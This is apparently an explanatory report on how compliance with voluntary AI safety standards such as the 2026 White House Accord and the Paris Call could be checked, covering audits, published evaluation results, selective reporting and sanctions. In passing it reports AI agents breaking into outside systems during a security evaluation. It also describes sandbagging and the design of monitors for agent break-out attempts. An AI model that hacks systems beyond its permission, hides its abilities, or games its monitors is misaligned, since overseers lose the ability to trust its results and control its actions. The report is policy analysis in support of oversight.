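# Verifiable compliance with voluntary AI safety standards: costs, published results, outside reproduction, auditors and sanctions

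## Voluntary AI safety standards and why compliance is hard to check

A voluntary AI safety standard is a set of requirements that an AI developer accepts without being legally required to. Some requirements apply to the model itself, such as refusing to help a user make a nerve agent. Others apply to the company, such as which tests it runs before a release, who reads the results, and whom it tells when something goes wrong. Forestry, coffee and electrical goods have had such standards for decades. They are unusually important in AI because the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has little binding federal law on the subject. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

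The developers that sign up to a standard are its members. Most of the attention goes to frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A standards body writes the standard, admits members and decides whether they comply. Where no such body exists, members in effect judge themselves. The basic unit of evidence is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Developers run most evaluations themselves, but outside parties, called evaluators, can run them too. An auditor is an outside party with the wider job of judging a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. It may check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether anybody read the alerts. One organisation can be both an evaluator and an auditor. The public mostly gets documents,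 the most important of which is the system card, where a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards.

### Why developers join

Compliance costs money and can delay a product, so a company needs a reason to sign up to a voluntary standard. The most obvious reason is reputation. The companies behind the White House Accord of September 2026 said that its controls and audits would give customers and the public confidence in their technology.

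Buyers, investors and insurers also increasingly want third-party evidence that AI products perform as their makers claim, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. When the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards organisation, launched three AI assessment schemes in October 2026, it cited a survey in which 67 percent of business leaders would trust AI tools more after validation by an external organisation. BSI sells such validation, which is a reason to treat the figure with caution. Insurers and investors must also consider legal risk. Duball notes that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots in its stock-market prospectus. A company facing that risk benefits from having an outside report to show an underwriter.

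Companies also adopt voluntary standards because they fear legislation. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced mandatory protections for frontier AI companies, with a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that no draft bill or start date exists yet. A company that can point to a working voluntary scheme has an argument against such laws, and if the argument fails, it has still helped shape their first draft. Governments sometimes invite companies to help shape the rules. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wants to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements.

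These motives require different levels of proof. A company that wants customers' trust has to convince people who can take their money elsewhere, so it should be willing to pay for a check that a less careful rival would fail. If the company wants to hold off a law, signing may be enough, because it only has to look cooperative until legislators turn to something else.

### Only the developer sees most of the evidence

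Nearly all the evidence of whether a developer keeps its promises is held inside the company. Staff can see how a model behaved during training, what early versions did before safeguards were added, how many times the team ran a test before getting the result it published, and which alarms went off. Outsiders get only the system card and the finished product. They can sometimes use these to attempt a reproduction, repeating a test to see whether the reported result holds. But results depend on the harness, the software that sets a model's prompts, tools, memory and budget during a test, and outsiders may know neither the harness nor the exact version of the model. This makes selective reporting easy. A developer can publish favourable results and leave out unfavourable ones, or the number of attempts, without stating anything false.

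Frontier companies currently do much of their own testing, so each developer is the primary assessor of the technology it creates, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two incidents from 2026 illustrate how outsiders learn about problems under this arrangement. In July, during a security evaluation, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, the New York Times reported that staff concerns about the security of OpenAI's models had gone unheeded months before the break-in. The newspaper drew on internal company emails, according to Duball. In the other incident, OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website. The Australian government, which could draw on a cross-agency review, called the disclosure inadequate, Piper Alderman reports.

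Access alone would not be enough to check compliance, because an auditor also has to know what to examine. According to the National Law Review's commentary on the Accord, developers have technical knowledge that regulators and other outsiders may lack.

### The free-rider problem

If outsiders cannot tell which members are careful, they judge all members alike. Each company's reputation then depends on the conduct of the others, and a weak member can skip the work and still benefit from the reputation the others have earned.

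An example with invented numbers shows why members of a standard may be tempted to stop complying. Ten developers join, and full compliance costs each of them $8 million a year. If all ten comply, the label brings each one $20 million a year in extra business, for a net gain of $12 million. For every member that stops complying, incidents and rumours reduce the label's value by $2 million a year for each of the ten. A member that quietly stops while the others comply saves $8 million and loses only $2 million, so it nets $18 million while the other nine drop to $10 million each. Every member gains the same $6 million by stopping, whatever the others do, but if all ten stop, the label becomes worthless and everyone nets zero.

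Now suppose a standards body inspects the members and takes the label away from any that it catches. Let *p* be the chance that it catches a cheat. A cheat among nine honest members can expect 18(1 − *p*) million dollars, an honest member gets 12, and so honesty pays once *p* is above one third. For a label worth *V*, a compliance cost *c* and a loss *d* for each cheat, the condition is

*p* > (*c* − *d*) / (*V* − *d*).

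The threshold falls when compliance costs less or the label is worth more. Nobody knows these values for AI developers, and the example assumes that outsiders learn nothing about individual members. If members publish results that others can verify, customers can tell them apart, and a member that cheats bears more of the loss. Honest members therefore face a free-rider problem largely because outsiders can't tell who complies.

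### Requirement, evidence, check, consequence

A standard that outsiders can check needs four things: a requirement, evidence of whether the member met it, a check of that evidence by someone other than the member, and a consequence that depends on the result. The consequence can be a benefit, such as the right to use a label. A penalty for breaking the standard is called a sanction.

A break at any one link makes the others useless. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia in the room. One sentence of the principles, which appears in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". No log or test result could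 ever show that a company had broken this, since nobody has fixed what share is proportionate. (In fairness, the drafters did not design the principles to shape regulation.)

Suppose instead that the requirement is specific, and members must test every model for hacking ability before release. If a member keeps no record of the tests, or keeps the record to itself, an auditor has nothing to examine. If a record exists but only the member's own staff read it, the public still has to take the company's word. And if an auditor finds that the company skipped the test but the company stays a member in good standing, the other members learn that they can skip tests without penalty. In the arithmetic above, a detection rate of one in three deters cheating only because a company caught cheating loses the label. Without that loss, the company gains $18 million by cheating, whatever the detection rate.

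### Pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared best practice. The Forum welcomed other organisations that develop frontier models and are willing to collaborate on their safety (Anthropic, 2023). The same year its members signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The four companies and several philanthropic donors then put over $10 million into an AI Safety Fund for outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes the fund as an important part of fulfilling that pledge. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul.

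Some of these pledges' requirements were fairly concrete, but no standards body was responsible for deciding whether a signatory had complied. Outside researchers have since used public information to score companies on how well they kept the 2023 commitments.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In an executive order the same day, Trump directed the US government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The executives who signed were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Microsoft, a founder of the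 Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

Each company promised to put four layers of controls and audits in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model does what its makers intend) during training and deployment. The text singles out cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
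2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this, receives the reports of the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company remedies the problems they find.

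The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law.

The one-page Accord covers a good deal of ground, and its third layer goes beyond what most developers had promised jointly before, but it would be hard to audit. The first layer lists subjects but sets no thresholds, so companies can claim to meet it whether they monitor their models lightly or closely. The National Law Review observes that the Accord contains no auditor qualifications, independence rules or test methods. The Accord also does not require companies to publish the audit reports, so the public may have to rely on the companies' own statements that they passed. There is no standards body, and no federal agency supervises compliance. The text sets no penalties, and the only consequence it includes is remediation,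 which a company's own board committee oversees. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball quotes Zuckerberg telling reporters that "this is a start".

Two months later, on 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories (the White House named SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI, which the Accord names) and published a timetable, reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place, and each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the Accord.

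The companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards fall due, which is odd because auditors judge practices against stated criteria. This order might make sense if the auditors are to help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also suggests that each company will have its own, although the promised regular meetings could produce a common text. In January, a committee of each company's own directors will judge whether the company has complied.

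### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been trying to set up a proper standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of US brokers. The idea goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a body to test the strongest AI models before their public release, with money that would "likely mostly come from industry". On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

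The companies first wanted federal oversight for the new body, but a draft executive order to establish it failed to win enough support inside the administration. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported on 24 September that the three were going ahead without the government. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, adds that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the government plan, and that the White House then told the three companies to reach a consensus within the industry before the state stepped in further.

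The Authority would reportedly support third-party testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and specify how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. It would also accredit independent audit firms and individual auditors. If such a body had existed in September, it could have supplied much of what the Accord lacks in requirements and checks.

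According to 李, the working group had not decided whether the Authority should run its own tests or leave them to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, which some members think has too few resources for the job. The membership rules were also undecided. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), though the standards could cover them later if their models grew capable enough. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere has already accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

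*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. In this respect, the comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which is supervised by a federal agency and can fine members or bar them from the trade. Under present plans, an AI developer that disliked one of the Authority's rulings could resign. 李 also reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by founding a new organisation, which does not necessarily solve the problem.

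It is safest to treat the Authority as a proposal until its founders announce it themselves. One news aggregator stated in October 2026 that it had launched, but better-placed reporting does not support this. The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan, writing on 28 September, also described a plan, which her outlet had not independently verified. CNA's account of the White House meeting on 3 December, which all three companies attended, does not mention the Authority.

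### The Paris call

The third arrangement of the autumn, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, has governments among its signatories. Participants agreed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Macron on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The official lists of signatories differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, which would explain the added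 governments but not the missing company. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The signatories went further on publication than those of the Accord. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, so that people can compare them, and to create a shared public repository. They also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. This last promise is strong, but it commits developers to nothing in countries without such standards.

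The clause on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording seems to let developers refuse outside testing in almost any case. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories also set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth. BetaKit adds that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

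The official texts differ on whether to include verification, which bears directly on compliance. In the Dutch version and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits verification from the list.

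## Writing requirements that an outsider can test

A requirement that outsiders can test has five parts: who must do what, for which models, by when, what evidence will show compliance, and what counts as failure. Many promises by AI developers include little beyond the first part.

If a company promises to test every model for hacking ability before release, an outsider checking the promise would need to know whether "every model" includes small updates to existing models, or models that only the company's own staff use. The outsider would also need to know whether "release" means the public launch or the day the first business customer gets access. Even if a model turned out to be very good at hacking, the company wouldn't have broken its promise, because it promised only to run a test.

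*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces how the scope of the 2023 commitments changed. The July version covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. A company could therefore argue that the July version did not cover a new model weaker than the best rival model, and that the September version did not cover any model slightly weaker than its own flagship. Neither version named anyone to rank the models.

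### Process, outcome and organisation

A process requirement obliges a member to carry out some activity, such as running a hacking test before release. It is usually the easiest kind to check because a dated log can show that the test took place, though not that the test was any good or that the model did well.

An outcome requirement sets a level that a model must reach or stay below, for instance that it must fail at least 95 of 100 specified break-ins. Checking it gives information about the model itself, but only under that test and harness. Tests of dangerous abilities also give testers a reason not to try hard, because a half-hearted attempt to bring out the model's skills produces a low score, which counts as a pass. The model may also conceal what it can do, which is known as sandbagging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025)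 lists this risk among the reasons why AI needs more proactive risk management than older industries. An outcome requirement therefore needs to be paired with a process requirement that fixes how hard the tester must try.

An organisational requirement concerns the company itself, such as having a risk officer or a committee of directors that meets every quarter. Minutes are enough to prove compliance, but a committee can meet on schedule and approve everything put in front of it. Three of the Accord's four layers are organisational, and the National Law Review points out that the text does not prescribe what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

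Outcome requirements still depend on organisational ones. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. It faults xAI for having risk thresholds but no procedure that connects a breach to a decision about deployment, so nobody at the company has to act when a model exceeds a threshold.

Stelling and colleagues recommend a format in which the company picks a measurable sign of danger (a "key risk indicator") and a measurable sign that safeguards work (a "key control indicator"), and sets a threshold for each. If the model crosses the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the control threshold. If they don't, the company pauses development or deployment until they do.

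### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to determine from outside whether companies had kept the eight White House commitments of 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt from the text, and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They accepted as evidence only what a company had itself published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks and journalism. A company earned a point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

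OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent and Apple came last with 13. The average was 53 percent. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The averages by commitment differ even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and other proof of origin for audio and images | 92% |
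| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find flaws) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights (the trained parameters) | 23% |

The paper is inconsistent on the last row. The abstract gives 17 percent, and Palantir is among the eleven companies with zero in the text, but it has full marks in the detailed table. That entry accounts for the whole difference between 17 and 23 percent.

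The top score, for watermarking, is high largely because the commitment's scope is loose. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they met the commitment without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment.

Vague wording hurt the scoring more. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 percent of the combinations, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each gave points at random to about half of the combinations would agree about half the time. One indicator was whether a company protects children. Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step, even where the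 company's other conduct worked against the goal. The indicator is worded so broadly that it's hard to say they were wrong.

The study's main limit is that a company could score zero either because it did nothing or because it did the work and published nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish, and they have a decent reason to stay silent on weight security, since details could help thieves. Some disclosure seems possible even there, because at least one company earned the point on each weight-security indicator. The scores are best read as a measure of how much companies had disclosed. A low average therefore reflects on the drafting of the commitments as much as on the companies, and most of the paper's advice is about drafting. Commitments should state a specific goal and the evidence that would prove it has been met, and they should fit the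 signatory's role in the industry. Companies should also report on what they did, perhaps six months after signing.

### The Seoul commitments

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework describes how a company will identify and manage severe risks from its models. Anyone could check online, without a rubric, whether a company had published one by the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every component of the promise.

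According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta and xAI had both published frameworks by mid-2026, while Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai still had none, although both had signed. The institute listed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's entry rests on the company's own answer to a survey. Outsiders could verify that a framework existed, but they had to rely on the company's word about whether it was followed.

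The documents are mostly weak. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for a young industry, so a comparison among peers may be more informative. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent. The researchers assessed only the documents, not the companies' conduct.

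Much of the weakness comes from the wording. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" a step, or would take it "as appropriate", even for decisions as large as pausing development. A company can't violate a commitment that says only that it may consider something. Stelling and colleagues note that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This makes the problem worse, because a company is safer from fines if its framework is vague.

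### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's assessment is broader. Its summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades for the overall score.

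On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Nobody else reached 1.5, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. (The report prints OpenAI's result as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.)

The institute itself raises some of the objections to its grades. It can't verify what companies say, so it assumes that official reports are truthful. It often can't tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit, and their individual grades are confidential, so an outsider with the same evidence could not recompute a grade. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, released a justification for each of their 480 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can dispute the specific justification.

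The Index also measures what the institute considers good conduct, which is broader than keeping promises. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another is whether it filled in the institute's own survey. A company could keep every commitment it made and still score badly on both. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. Because the Index is repeated every half year with mostly stable indicators, it is good at showing change, and it showed that several companies had weakened their pledges. But it can't show whether a member has complied with a standard.

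### Rewriting "robust internal controls"

The White House Accord calls for "robust internal processes and controls". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the Accord, asks which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are robust. To show how much the word "robust" leaves unspecified, the table rewrites one small part of the Accord, its concern that models might access technical systems in unintended ways. Every number and date in the right-hand column is invented.

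| Part | In the Accord | Illustrative criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who does what | Each company has robust controls | The member runs a monitor that alerts on-call staff when an AI agent tries to reach a system outside its approved list |
| Which models | Frontier models | Every model that the member runs with network access, including those only its own staff use |
| By when | No date for a test | First test by 31 March 2027, then one every quarter, with a report within 30 days |
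| Evidence | An outside assessment, by no stated method | A team that did not build the monitor stages 200 unannounced break-out attempts from the current test list; the member keeps all logs for three years, opens them to the auditor and publishes the number caught |
| Failure | None stated | Staff get an alert within 15 minutes in fewer than 190 of the 200 attempts, or a log is missing, or the report is late |

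The criterion combines the three kinds of requirement: a process (staging the attempts), an outcome (190 out of 200) and an organisational rule (separating the testers from the monitor's builders).

With a numerical threshold, a checker can also calculate how strong the evidence from a pass is. Suppose that each attempt has the same independent chance of being caught. A monitor that catches 90 percent of such attempts in the long run would pass less than 1 percent of the time, so a pass is strong evidence that the monitor is better than that. A monitor that catches exactly 95 percent would pass about 58 percent of the time, and one that catches 97.5 percent would pass about 99 percent of the time. A member that wants to pass reliably therefore needs a monitor that performs better than the threshold.

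Those figures assume one test per quarter. If a member can run the test twice without disclosing it and report the better result, the 95 percent monitor passes 83 percent of the time instead of 58. The criterion therefore needs another sentence stating that every test counts, including any that the member abandons halfway. A pass also covers only break-outs that resemble those on the list, which leads to the main objection to writing rules this way.

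### Do precise rules age too fast?

The National Law Review argues that a framework which prescribes every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, and that a duty to have effective, independently tested controls may age considerably better. Cato similarly argues that overly prescriptive rules harm innovation and that the Accord's flexibility lets companies and government adapt. Capability tests provide good evidence for the concern about obsolescence. The Future of Life Institute reports that AI systems increasingly saturated these tests in the first half of 2026. Once every new model scores near the maximum on a test, a threshold on that test no longer separates a dangerous model from an ordinary one.

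The other half of the objection is that the requirement can lead to box-ticking. A company that knows the 200 break-out attempts in advance can build a monitor that catches those 200 and little else, and it will then be certified as having controls that work.

A standard can stay current without frequent rewriting if it separates the duty to test from the list of tests. The standard itself contains a sentence that seldom changes, such as "the member shall run every test on the current list before release". The list is a separate, dated document, which the standards body replaces as tests stop being useful. Building codes work this way when they cite a particular edition of an electrical standard. Checkers need the date to determine which tests applied to which model. Each edition should stay in force until the next one takes effect, so that a late revision never leaves members with no tests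 to run.

A dated list of tests only partly addresses the concern about box-ticking. The standards body can keep some test items secret until the day of the test, which makes them harder to train for, but a list can't cover dangers its writers haven't thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and a standard made only of listed tests would leave the same gap. Such a standard also needs at least one open-ended process requirement. For example, it could require skilled people who did not build the model to spend a set number of days trying to make it do harm and to write down whatever they find. A checker can confirm the days and the write-up, but not how imaginatively the testers searched.

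Governments face the same choice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in company frameworks among the design choices that California still has to make. The law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify the claims. This works only if the claims are specific enough to be disproved.

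### Who may change the standard

A replaceable list gives a lot of power to whoever replaces it. At present, each developer holds that power over its own framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a pledge that the company would pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, the company now commits only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that the retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided similar pledges. Still, Anthropic's current policy is not a general collapse. The same reviewers judged it the most detailed of the frameworks they graded, and credited it with outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

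A serious argument for dropping such a pledge is that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to rivals who take less care. Whether or not that is right, the revision shows how little others can rely on a requirement that a developer writes for itself. Anthropic broke no rule by changing its policy, because the policy was its own. A member that can rewrite its own requirements avoids the risk of getting caught that non-compliance carried in the free-rider example, however good the auditors are.

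The new kind of condition is also harder to check. An outsider can often establish whether a company paused, but would need to know what several competitors were doing in private to establish whether their conduct justified continuing.

The mildest way a standards body could restrict revision is to require notice. A member, or the body itself, would announce a change some weeks before it takes effect, so that customers, staff and critics can object while they might still influence it. Publishing the reasons, with the old and new wording side by side, would also leave a record of the change. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without clear justification, and that without change logs outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment. But a company that is willing to take the criticism can give notice, publish its reasons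 and go ahead anyway.

A vote is stronger, because no member can then loosen the rule alone. It also partly answers the argument about rivals, since the same rule binds all members at once. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed a similar idea in 2026, the option of a joint pause, on condition that well-resourced competitors in several countries stop at the same time under verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute notes that the companies' proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would adjudicate. A standards body would have to write these parts of the requirement before anyone could vote on them.

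Voting has a weakness too, because the voters are competitors who share an interest in easy rules. They may also share an interest in rules that newcomers struggle to meet. Cato observes that smaller companies were not included when the Accord's signatories settled its terms. A standards body could reserve some votes for people who work for no member, and require a larger majority to loosen a rule than to tighten one. It should also hold each model to the version of the standard in force when its training began, unless the newer version is stricter. Otherwise members will be most tempted to relax a threshold when one of their models is about to fail it.

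## Publishing evaluation results, including failures

A member that has to accept someone else's threshold can still choose which results to compare with it. Its staff decide which run of a test to report, which version of the model to test, which tests to mention and when to publish. They may have good reasons for each decision, such as a run that crashed, a version that was a rough draft, or a test that contained wrong answers. But when people decide after seeing the scores, the published figure usually makes the model look better than it is.

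### How choosing inflates a score

A model's score on the same test varies between runs, partly because language models choose their words with some randomness. In an invented example, a test measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and a standard sets the pass mark at 85 percent. One model's scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 80 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of its runs score between 75 and 85 percent. The model should fail, and in a single run it usually does. If the developer repeats the test and reports only the best run, the model's chance of passing rises quickly.

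| Runs | Average score of the best run | Chance that the best run reaches 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 29% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 58% |
| 10 | 87.7% | 82% |
| 20 | 89.3% | 97% |

The best of *n* runs scores *μ* + *σe* on average, where *μ* is the model's own average, *σ* is the standard deviation, and *e* is the average largest value among *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten runs, *e* is about 1.54, so a model with an average of 80 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points would have an average best score of 80 + 5 × 1.54, or about 87.7 percent. The average of all ten runs would reach 85 percent less than once in a thousand times. A reader who knew that the developer had picked the best of ten could discount the score, so the number of runs, which costs nothing to print, is one of the most useful figures in a report.

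Choosing among versions of a model is harder to judge, because the versions differ in their true refusal rates. Suppose the true rates of ten versions average 80 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck in a single run adds a standard deviation of 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5, since 3² + 4² = 5², and the best score again averages 87.7. On average, only 9/25 of the gain over 80 is real, so the winning version's true rate is about 82.8 percent. The developer has found a better-than-average version but overstated its refusal rate by about five points.

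A developer can choose which test results to publish even if it runs each test only once. A new model that is exactly as safe as the old one will score higher by chance on about half of 20 tests, and a system card that reports only those tests will show an improvement on every line. The developer can also publish the good results at launch and the others weeks later, after customers have adopted the model.

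### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in the journals

To measure selective reporting, researchers need a complete list of tests, including unpublished ones. Medicine has such a list for some drugs because a company seeking US approval for a drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, and the FDA sees the plans before the trials start.

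*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compares the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published results. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that the researchers thought made them look positive, and three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials (48 of 51) appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51 percent of all the trials positive. The published results also made the drugs look 32 percent more effective than the full set did.

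The researchers could not establish whether companies had withheld papers or journals had rejected them. There would be less doubt about who withheld an AI evaluation result, because developers publish their own system cards.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows a larger set of 105 trials, 52 of them negative or questionable. Of those 52, 27 went unpublished. Ten became positive in print because their papers left out unfavourable outcomes or switched the main outcome with a secondary one. Another five were published with summaries that called the treatment effective. A hurried reader would have recognised only the remaining ten as negative.

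Trial registries address this problem by having researchers describe a trial in a public database before it begins, so that others can notice if the results never appear or the main outcome changes. The US registry opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 a committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials whose researchers had registered them in advance. In 2005 registrations rose by 73 percent within five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results.

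Reporting improved for newer drugs. In a follow-up under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals, and seven of the 15 negative ones (47 percent) appeared as negative, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. Journals exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much as before. Their list of trials suggests that registration may have helped, since all 22 trials with a registry number reached print in some form, while the six that never reached a journal all lack one. But five of those six tested the same drug, so the pattern may reflect one company's habits. Registration also did not guarantee honest reporting. Two registered trials that had failed appeared only in a joint paper, which reported a success after using a different method to account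 for patients who dropped out.

Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to credit the new rules with a major part of the improvement, but say that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused it anyway. Enforcement of the law has been lax, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. Researchers wanted to publish, and the journals could refuse anyone who had not registered. A standards body could withhold its label in the same way.

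### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

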